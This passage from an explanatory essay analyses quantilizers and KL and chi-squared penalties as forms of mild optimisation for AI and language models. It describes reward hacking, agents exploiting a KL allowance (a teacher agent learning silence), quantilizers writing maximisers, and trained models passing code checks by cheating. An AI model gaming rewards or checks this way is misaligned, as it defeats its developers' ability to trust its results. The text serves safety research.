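Any rule that returns one of 75 draws has an expected hidden cost of at most 75 times the base cost, however it chooses among them. Softening the selection therefore left that limit unchanged, but it made the rule rely less on the highest score. There seems to have been a best level of reliance, as there is a best q.

Yu and colleagues compared their penalty on unfamiliar responses with several softer forms of best-of-n sampling. The penalty resisted reward hacking better. Combining the penalty with the softer forms gave results about as stable as the penalty alone, so in this experiment, correcting the score mattered more than relying on it less.

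## When does a quantilizer stop being safe?

MIRI pointed out when it announced Taylor's paper that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base distribution.

### Ten choices in a row

Suppose the village committee keeps its fundraising AI for ten months. In any month, a human fundraiser would have a 10% chance of taking out a loan, regardless of what happened in earlier months. A loan brings in more money than anything else, so it ranks highest on U. The village can repay nine loans, but a tenth loan would bankrupt it.

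Human fundraisers have a one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) chance of borrowing in all ten months. An AI that quantilizes each month with q = 0.1 chooses from the top 10% of actions, which are all loans, so it is certain to borrow every month and bankrupt the village. Quantilizing makes each loan ten times as likely, which over ten months makes the whole sequence ten billion times as likely.

The AI could instead quantilize once, over complete ten-month plans. Each plan is then at most ten times as likely as it would be with human fundraisers, so the chance of ten loans is at most one in a billion. This AI takes out just under three loans on average, compared with one for the humans.

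Designers could also keep the monthly choices and raise q. To limit the factor for the whole sequence to ten, they would need a q of about 0.79 each month. For a thousand choices, q would have to be about 0.998, and the agent would barely differ from an imitator.

Repetition is much less dangerous if the hidden costs add up across months and each month's cost depends only on that month's action. If the cost each month is then at most ten times the base cost, the total is also at most ten times the base total. Taylor studied repeated choices under an assumption like this. The assumption fails for bankruptcy, because the harm comes from a combination of loans that are harmless separately.

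Quantilizing over complete plans avoids the problem but is hard to compute. A plan has to specify an action for every situation that could arise. With five possible actions and two possible results each month, a ten-month plan covers 1,023 situations, so there are 5¹⁰²³, or about 10⁷¹⁵, different plans. The agent can sample plans instead of listing them, but it still has to predict the outcome of each one it samples. Carey could rank complete attempts at his three games because he had recordings with final scores, but an AI that will act in the world for years has no such recordings.

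### Limiting the time spent in each state

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) completed a method that makes the calculation manageable for one class of problems. In these problems, the world is a finite Markov decision process, which has a fixed list of states. The chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty, which is never negative and averages at most k under the reference policy.

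Kosoy's agent limits how much time it spends in each state, rather than how often it takes each action. It picks the policy with the highest value of:

average reward − k × (largest ratio of its time in a state to the reference policy's time there)

For example, if the reference policy spends 2% of its time in some state and the agent spends 20%, the ratio is 10. If k is £50, an adversary who puts the whole penalty on that state can do £500 of harm. The agent can never enter a state that the reference policy never enters, since the ratio would be infinite.

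If each state records how many loans the village has taken out, bankruptcy is a state that human fundraisers almost never reach, so the formula steers the agent away from it. If the states record only the current month's action, the penalty for the tenth loan can't be assigned to any state, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Designers therefore have to know roughly what kind of history could matter, even if they don't know which states are harmful.

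Kosoy proved that, when each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. Kosoy's earlier algorithm approximates this policy as closely as desired, and the later one finds it exactly. Both run in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In this setting, quantilizing over policies is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

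The method requires the agent to know the transition probabilities and to see which state it is in. The number of states must also be manageable, and adding ten yes-or-no facts to the description of the world multiplies that number by 1,024.

Another design quantilizes over short stretches of behaviour and ranks each one by how highly a person would rate the position at its end. In chess, each stretch would lead to a position that the player considers good but would have needed luck to reach herself. Over a whole game, this could produce much better play than hers. However, the design relies on her judgement each time it selects a stretch. Computers are so much better at chess than people that she may misjudge many of the moves that both she and the computer rate highly.

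### An unsafe base distribution

According to Demski's post *Recursive Quantilizers II*, if the base distribution leads to catastrophe with probability c, a quantilizer does so with probability at most c/q. If c is 0.001 and q is 0.01, this bound is 10%. Once c is as large as q, the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees any safety.

Designers can't easily check that c is small by carrying out actions sampled from the base distribution. To be 95% confident that c is below one in a million, they would need about three million trials without a catastrophe, and any of those trials could cause one. Even then, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a catastrophe as often as one time in 10,000. Reviewing proposed actions without carrying them out is safer, but it catches only the dangers that reviewers recognise.

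Some harms arise only when many actions are combined. The abstract of Taylor's paper gives the example of a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Many copies of a quantilizer could cause a crash too. Suppose each human trader sells a certain share on 1% of days, and a single sale is harmless. If 10,000 traders decide independently, about 100 of them sell on a given day. But if 10,000 copies of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 all rank selling highest today, all 10,000 sell. Each copy's guarantee is correct, because its own sale is harmless, but the market may still crash.

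The best reply is to treat the behaviour of all the copies as one action and quantilize over that. With q still at 0.01, the copies would make about 127 sales on average. This approach requires the copies to coordinate on a single random draw. It also requires a model of how thousands of people behave together, including during a panic, when their decisions are not independent.

Designers would probably have to learn the base distribution from examples of human behaviour. If the learned model predicts a person almost perfectly, it gives one action nearly all the probability, and the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from. If it predicts her less well, the spread of actions may reflect the model's errors more than her behaviour. Designers could instead model the plans she might have thought of, since people often miss a plan only because it didn't occur to them. But the designers would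 then have less evidence that the plans are safe, because nobody has carried most of them out.

A model's errors matter most in new situations. Suppose people would take a disastrous action one time in a million, but a model with no data on the situation assigns it a probability of 1%. If U ranks that action highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it every time. The guarantee still holds relative to the model but not relative to people. Lowering q gives more weight to actions the model assigns low probability, which are also the ones with the least data.

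A commenter on *Recursive Quantilizers II* suggests that an AI could revert to a safe baseline policy in any situation outside a list of acceptable ones, which people could extend over time. This would have prevented the disaster in the example if the AI had recognised that the situation was new. But it makes the AI less useful in acceptable situations that the list omits.

People may also change their behaviour in response to how they are selected. An exchange in the comments on Carey's post *When to use quantilization* concerns a school that hires at random from teachers who score above some performance threshold. This works well if the scores include only a limited amount of counterfeit performance. But if every teacher exploits the measure as far as possible, for instance by teaching to the test, that limit no longer holds. The school could use records from before anyone knew about its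 rule, although these would gradually go out of date.

### When good results are rare

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its successes as well as its failures. If a plan from the base distribution succeeds with probability p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q. The table assumes that the base distribution leads to catastrophe one time in a million.

| Chance that a plan from the base distribution succeeds | Largest q that could make success certain | Limit on the chance of catastrophe |
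|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | None |

A larger q lowers the maximum probability of catastrophe and of success by the same factor, so no choice of q can make up for a base distribution in which catastrophes are about as common as successes. According to LessWrong, the same concern applies to the long run. If good long-term outcomes are very improbable given the status quo, a quantilizer's policies would probably not achieve them.

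A quantilizer's help can also be measured in bits. Picking from the best quarter of human plans is roughly like letting a powerful optimiser answer two yes-or-no questions for the planner. When q is one in a million, the optimiser can answer about 20. A quantilizer therefore resembles an AI that people try to keep safe by restricting its output to a few bits, and its usefulness is limited in a similar way.

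A better base distribution can relax that limit. Random motor commands would almost never get a robot to make coffee, so a quantilizer that started from them would need an extremely small q. But if people steering the robot with a joystick make coffee half the time, a quantilizer based on their attempts could succeed nearly every time with q = 0.25.

Designers can also make the task easier. If they want an AI to make one paperclip, they can give it steel, a way to melt it and a pair of robot arms, so that many ordinary plans will work. That doesn't help with problems that people have no idea how to solve. *When to use quantilization* makes the related point that imitating human reasoning can basically produce an AI that thinks faster than people but not better.

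Developers who need rare successes will be tempted to lower q. In the second row of the table, one plan in 1,000 succeeds. With q = 0.1, the AI succeeds at most 1% of the time. Lowering q to 0.01 raises that limit to 10%, and lowering it to 0.001 could make success certain. But going from 0.1 to 0.001 also raises the limit on the probability of catastrophe from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

The developer sees the extra successes immediately but probably won't see the extra risk. Even if each run has a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the first 100 runs have a 90% chance of passing without one. Those runs could then seem to justify an even smaller q, especially if a competitor already uses one.

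### Would a quantilizer build a maximiser?

LessWrong's page on mild optimisation claims that quantilizers, unlike satisficers, are not indifferent to becoming or building maximisers. The theorem only limits how often a quantilizer builds a maximiser and does not prove that it would keep its own design. The page treats this kind of stability as the main unsolved part of mild optimisation.

A base distribution drawn from human behaviour probably contains no examples of a quantilizer rewriting itself, since people aren't quantilizers. But it may well include people building other optimisers. Suppose that 1% of programmers would do a task by writing a quantilizer and another 1% by writing a maximiser. If the maximiser has a higher expected U than anything else they might write, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will write a maximiser every time.

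A quantilizer could become less safe if its base distribution comes from a more capable source. According to LessWrong, a sufficiently advanced human intelligence would eventually get lazy and build an AI to do its work, because that takes limited effort. Designers could try to remove such actions from the base distribution, but they would need to recognise a maximiser in whatever form it took. Forbidding satisficers to build maximisers raises the same difficulty.

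### Quantilizing the search for a safe base distribution

In 2018, Demski proposed recursive quantilization for designers who don't know which base distribution is safe. The AI could learn one from human feedback, but it would have to search for hypotheses that fit the feedback, and a hard search could exploit errors in the feedback. So the AI quantilizes that search too. This requires a safe distribution over possible base distributions, which the AI also has to learn, and so on.

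The AI starts with very broad beliefs about what is safe, so at first it barely optimises and mostly asks people questions. Demski hoped that the levels could share what they learned, so that the AI would acquire something like a general human sense of which methods are suspicious. He worried mainly that people would struggle to give useful feedback even a few levels up. It is hard to judge a plan, and much harder to judge whether a distribution contains only distributions that a learning algorithm will evaluate correctly.

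*Recursive Quantilizers II* gives a more definite version, in which an AI selects among question-answering systems that can also propose base distributions and scoring rules for other systems. People supply the first distribution and the first scoring rule, and the AI quantilizes to get a better distribution of systems. It then samples two of these systems, asks one for a new base distribution and the other for a new scoring rule, and quantilizes again, with no system ever evaluating itself.

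Demski points out that the guarantee weakens with every round. If the first distribution leads to catastrophe one time in a million and q is 0.1, the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe is one in 100,000 after one round and one in 10,000 after two. After six rounds it reaches 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The total risk might still stay small if each round made the systems much better at detecting danger. For example, if the first round carried a risk of one in 100,000 and each later round carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed one in 50,000. Demski has no argument that the systems would improve fast enough.

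He also thinks the target may be too narrow, because for every system that has learned human values there may be many others with different but equally coherent values. If these are ten times as common in the base distribution, then c is about ten times the q needed to find a good system, and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Errors could also spread, since a bad scoring rule can select a bad system, which then supplies a bad rule or distribution for the next round.

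In a comment, Demski suggests starting from a good system and sampling only small modifications of it, so that the base distribution has to be safe only near that system. But it is hard to define "small" so that it excludes every dangerous change. For instance, a system might keep its current values but become slightly more willing to reverse them later. Demski also proposes stopping whenever the AI can't find a clear improvement, but he suspects quantilizers may be the wrong starting point for this project.

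### Flaws in the definition of mildness

Yudkowsky objects that any imperfect definition of mild optimisation may have a loophole that allows a lot of optimisation, and that Goodhart's curse may then select for the loophole. He still thinks mild optimisation could prevent many failures if it works most of the time.

Choosing at random protects against a loophole that is rare in the base distribution, because the limit on rare harmful actions covers it too. But if 1% of the actions use the loophole, they may make up the entire top 1%, and choosing among them at random makes no difference. The programmers who write maximisers are an example, because the definition treats writing a program as one ordinary action, whatever the program does afterwards.

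If people fix the base distribution and q in advance, both are less exposed to selection, because the agent searches only over actions. An error in either could still be disastrous, but the agent would not be searching for errors in them. This protection weakens if the agent's behaviour affects the data that people use to update the base distribution, and it disappears in recursive quantilization, where the agent searches over base distributions directly.

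## Does keeping a language model close to a reference model work as mild optimisation?

Quantilizers remain mostly theoretical, but developers of language models have long used a related method. When they train a model on human feedback, they subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty restrains optimisation, but it limits how much the model changes on average, so it can still allow an enormous increase in the probability of a rare response.

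### The objective and its optimum

Let P(x) be the probability that the reference model gives response x, and Q(x) the probability that the trained model gives it. Training tries to maximise:

average U − β × KL(Q, P)

The KL divergence here is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over the trained model's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible Q is:

Q\*(x) = P(x) × exp(U(x)/β) / Z

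Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best, rearrange the formula to get U(x) = β log(Q\*(x)/P(x)) + β log Z, then put that into the objective, which becomes:

β log Z − β × KL(Q, Q\*)

Only the second part depends on Q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when Q equals Q\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

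For example, suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 4. The best policy flatters 17% of the time with β = 1 and 80% of the time with β = 0.5.

The next table compares this policy with best-of-100 sampling and a quantilizer when U is normally distributed under the reference model. Average U is in standard deviations above the reference average.

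| Policy | KL divergence, in nats | Average U | Largest possible increase in a response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 100 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.37 | 3.6 | 2.69 | No limit |

The KL-penalised policy gets the highest U, and its KL divergence from the reference model is no larger than that of best-of-100. But it makes a response that scores five standard deviations above average more than 18,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model, and this factor keeps growing with the score.

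### A weaker guarantee than a cap

Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some disaster, and training raises this to 1% while leaving everything else in proportion. The disaster is now ten million times as likely. The logarithm of ten million is about 16, and weighting it by the 1% probability adds 0.16 nats to the KL divergence. The other responses become slightly rarer, which subtracts 0.01, so the total is about 0.15 nats, far less than the 3.6 nats of best-of-100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the probability of the same disaster to at most one in ten million.

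The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to such changes. It is the average of Q(x)/P(x) over the trained model's responses, minus 1, so it uses the factor itself instead of its logarithm. In this example it is about 100,000, compared with 49 for best-of-100 and 99 for the quantilizer.

Designers could allow a model to move exactly as far as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does, by any of these measures. The limits would permit very different things:

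| Limit on the trained model | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | About 25% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | About 1 in 3,200 |
| No response more than 100 times as likely | 1 in 10 million |

A limit on chi-squared divergence is therefore a compromise, but it is still much weaker than a quantilizer's cap. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* groups these measures into one family, the Rényi divergences, each with its own order. KL divergence has order 1, and chi-squared divergence corresponds to order 2. As the order approaches infinity, only the largest proportional increase in probability matters, and an agent that weighs U against this increase is a quantilizer.

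A strict limit can also make an agent useless. The post gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. If it learns a base distribution by imitating people's attempts, samples from that distribution will rarely solve a puzzle, so a quantilizer will usually fail unless q is tiny. An agent with a looser limit could solve the puzzle, but we would have little assurance that it did so in a human way.

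The penalty would do little to discourage the rare disaster, though training won't necessarily find it. In the legal-reasoning experiment, accuracy fell sharply after the model had moved less than 0.01 nats from the reference model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The problem is worst when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. A stronger KL penalty therefore doesn't rule these policies out.

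The proof constructs one by picking a high score t and raising the total probability of all responses that score above t. If t is very high, the model needs to give these responses only rarely to raise its average score a lot, and such rare changes add little KL divergence from the reference model.

For example, suppose V is standard normal and the error has the heavy tail used earlier (Student's t with two degrees of freedom). The table shows what it takes to raise average U by 10.

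| Responses made more likely | Their probability under the reference model | Their new probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those scoring above 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 0.30 |
| Those scoring above 1,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.5% | 0.041 |
| Those scoring above 10,000 | 1 in 200 million | 0.05% | 0.0053 |

The gain takes less KL divergence as the scores get higher. If the error were standard normal instead, raising average U by 10 with the least KL divergence would take 25 nats, and half of the gain would be real value.

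In the heavy-tailed case, almost none of the gain is an increase in V. When V is standard normal, a policy within 0.0053 nats of the reference model can't change average V by more than about 0.1 in either direction. Kwa and his co-authors prove more generally that if V is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference model's as the KL divergence approaches zero. This part of the argument doesn't assume that error and value are independent. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, this guarantee doesn't hold if V is heavy-tailed too, and average V could even fall without limit.

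Conversely, they prove that if error and value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then average V under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case real reward models resemble. The larger model, Starling, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, but chat responses are a more realistic test.

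Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score too highly. The best string they found scored only 2.24, and it was very improbable under the Llama model. Training the model to produce it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by less than 0.03. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence would raise the average by about five standard deviations.

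This is good evidence that the theorem's high-reward policies that stay close to the reference model were not available for this reward model, at least to the search method they used. It's weaker evidence about other reward models. They point out that many real-world quantities have heavy tails, so future sources of reward might too. Designers could rule out heavy tails by clipping the reward to a fixed range, but clipping can misstate the goal. For example, a trading agent would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the range.

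Light-tailed errors don't make the penalty sufficient either. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, V fell as optimisation continued, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and his co-authors think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on value, because whatever makes a reward model badly overrate a response also tends to make the response bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

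### When the reference model is an imitation

So far, we have assumed that the reference model is safe. But a language model only predicts what people would write, and it has to give some probability to things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an agent can exploit this.

Staying close to a good model of a person doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. Suppose she never takes a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The model is still good, since the KL divergence from her behaviour to its predictions is only 0.01 nats. An agent that matches the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it takes the action 1% of the time.

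Their main theorem shows that more data may hardly help. It applies to an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data and any event E that has never happened, there is another hypothesis in which people behave the same way until E happens and then do whatever earns the most reward. Data from before E fit both hypotheses equally well, so the imitator must still give the second one non-negligible weight.

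If adding the switch makes the program 20 bits longer, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that waits for E and then pursues reward without restraint therefore has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most about 14 nats over its whole lifetime, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events because it can't refute a hypothesis that they lead to doom. Here, the KL constraint allows the agent to misbehave after E because nothing observed before E can refute the second hypothesis.

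With more data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so describing the switch takes a longer program. But the paper containing the theorem also proves that this effect is extraordinarily slow, and compares it to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real language model is an ideal imitator, so the paper also reports an experiment. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

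With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward each time. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of what was left. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

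GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. A policy could produce only one kind of conversation and stay within 10 nats of the reference model, if that kind made up at least one in 22,000 of the reference model's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the reference model that imitates them.

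The experiment was small, with three usable agents at each setting, and the only harm was that the teacher was rude. It supports the claim that a model can switch to a simple behaviour its demonstrators would avoid without moving far from the reference model. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

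It also shows why an average per token can mislead. When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the total allowance the same, silences were just as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The agent used its allowance once to change its behaviour, and the longer conversation gave it more time to benefit.

Their proposed repair, which they summarise as "Don't do anything I mightn't do", uses a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates, and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose two actions have probabilities of 70% and 30% under one model, and 50% each under another. The imitator uses 50% and 30%, and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than she would, so an agent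 that stays within a given distance of the imitator is at least as close to her.

Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and his co-authors hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in it might share the same gap. This can also happen with ensembles of reward models.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

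Another repair keeps the reference model but changes the penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that U and V have some correlation r under the reference policy. They prove a lower limit on the gain in V, with both gains in standard deviations:

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The proof treats U as a mixture of V and an error uncorrelated with it. A policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any gain in U beyond the most that the error could contribute must therefore come from V.

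For example, suppose r is 0.8. A policy that raises U by 1.5 with a divergence of 4 must raise V by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or about 0.4. If it raises U by 2.5 with a divergence of 100, the lower bound on the change in V is about −4.4, so V might fall a lot. With normally distributed scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would need a correlation above 0.96 for the lower bound to be positive. The bound describes the worst case, so V could still rise with a much lower correlation.

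The theorem covers the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there, much like Kosoy's limit on time spent in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time barely changes its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, a penalty on actions alone is equivalent to one on both states and actions.

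Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
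| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions only | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that happened without one. Including states accounted for most of the difference in the insulin task, and switching to chi-squared for most of it in the grid. For the language model, chi-squared did better by only 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Each figure also uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer couldn't measure.

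*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO) by changing one line of the method. If rewards range from 0 to R and β is the strength of the penalty, a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. With the chi-squared penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

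They illustrate the difference with a model that can give four responses. The numbers below come from applying their formulas to a dataset of 100 comparisons, with β = 0.1. The model gives an ordinary response, worth 0.5, 50% of the time, a useless one 49% of the time, and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. One rare response is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. There is a 13% chance that the dataset contains neither rare response, in which case the reward model can only identify the good one by chance.

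| Penalty | Chance of giving the favoured rare response | Average V if the guess is wrong | Average V if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chi-squared with KL | 3% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The reference model averages about 0.26, so a wrong guess under the KL penalty makes the model worse than it was before training. The chi-squared penalty prevents this but gives up most of the gain from a right guess. If both guesses are equally likely, the two penalties do about equally well on average. Like other pessimistic rules, the chi-squared penalty is worth using mainly when a bad result matters more than an equally large good one.

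Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough data, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee, because its errors can depend on the policy that the data cover worst. Their guarantee requires a form of realizability, meaning that the set of models that training can produce must include the best one under the penalty.

### Adjusting the pressure after training

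Designers can also leave the model unchanged and limit selection when it answers, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which V inevitably falls if n is too large, and proposes a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the setting at which to stop.

The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and keeps the best. When rewards are uniformly distributed, this comes very close to the KL-penalised optimum without training the model. Designers can adjust the average number of draws smoothly, whereas the n in best-of-n has to be a whole number. In the paper's experiments, hedging in these ways did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n, with little extra computation. But designers still need some measurements of V or of a good substitute to find the right setting.

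### Rewards that a program can check

In October 2024, Cohen and his co-authors wrote that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty for diverging from a purely predictive model. That claim is too old to establish what developers do in 2026. The case for a penalty is also different when a program checks the answers, for instance by running tests on code.

Suppose U is 1 if a response passes the check and 0 if it fails. U then cannot have heavy tails, and the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. If the reference model passes with probability p, this factor is below 1/p and approaches 1/p as the penalty weakens. In the limit, the policy is exactly a quantilizer with q = p.

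It therefore has a quantilizer's weaknesses too. The penalty preserves the reference model's ratio of cheating to honest work. If the reference model solves a problem honestly 1% of the time and passes the check by cheating 0.1% of the time, about 9% of the trained model's passing answers will be cheats. On a harder problem, where honest solutions are one in a million and successful cheats are one in 10,000, about 99% will be.

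A strong penalty would also prevent the model from learning hard tasks. If the model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of passing and β is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty still passes only about 2% of the time. Developers who want the model to learn such tasks therefore have a reason to weaken or drop the penalty.

If training drops it entirely, there is no cap. Every policy that always passes then gets the same top score, whether it solves the problems or always cheats, so the objective does not favour solving over cheating. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that capable models can find ways to cheat.
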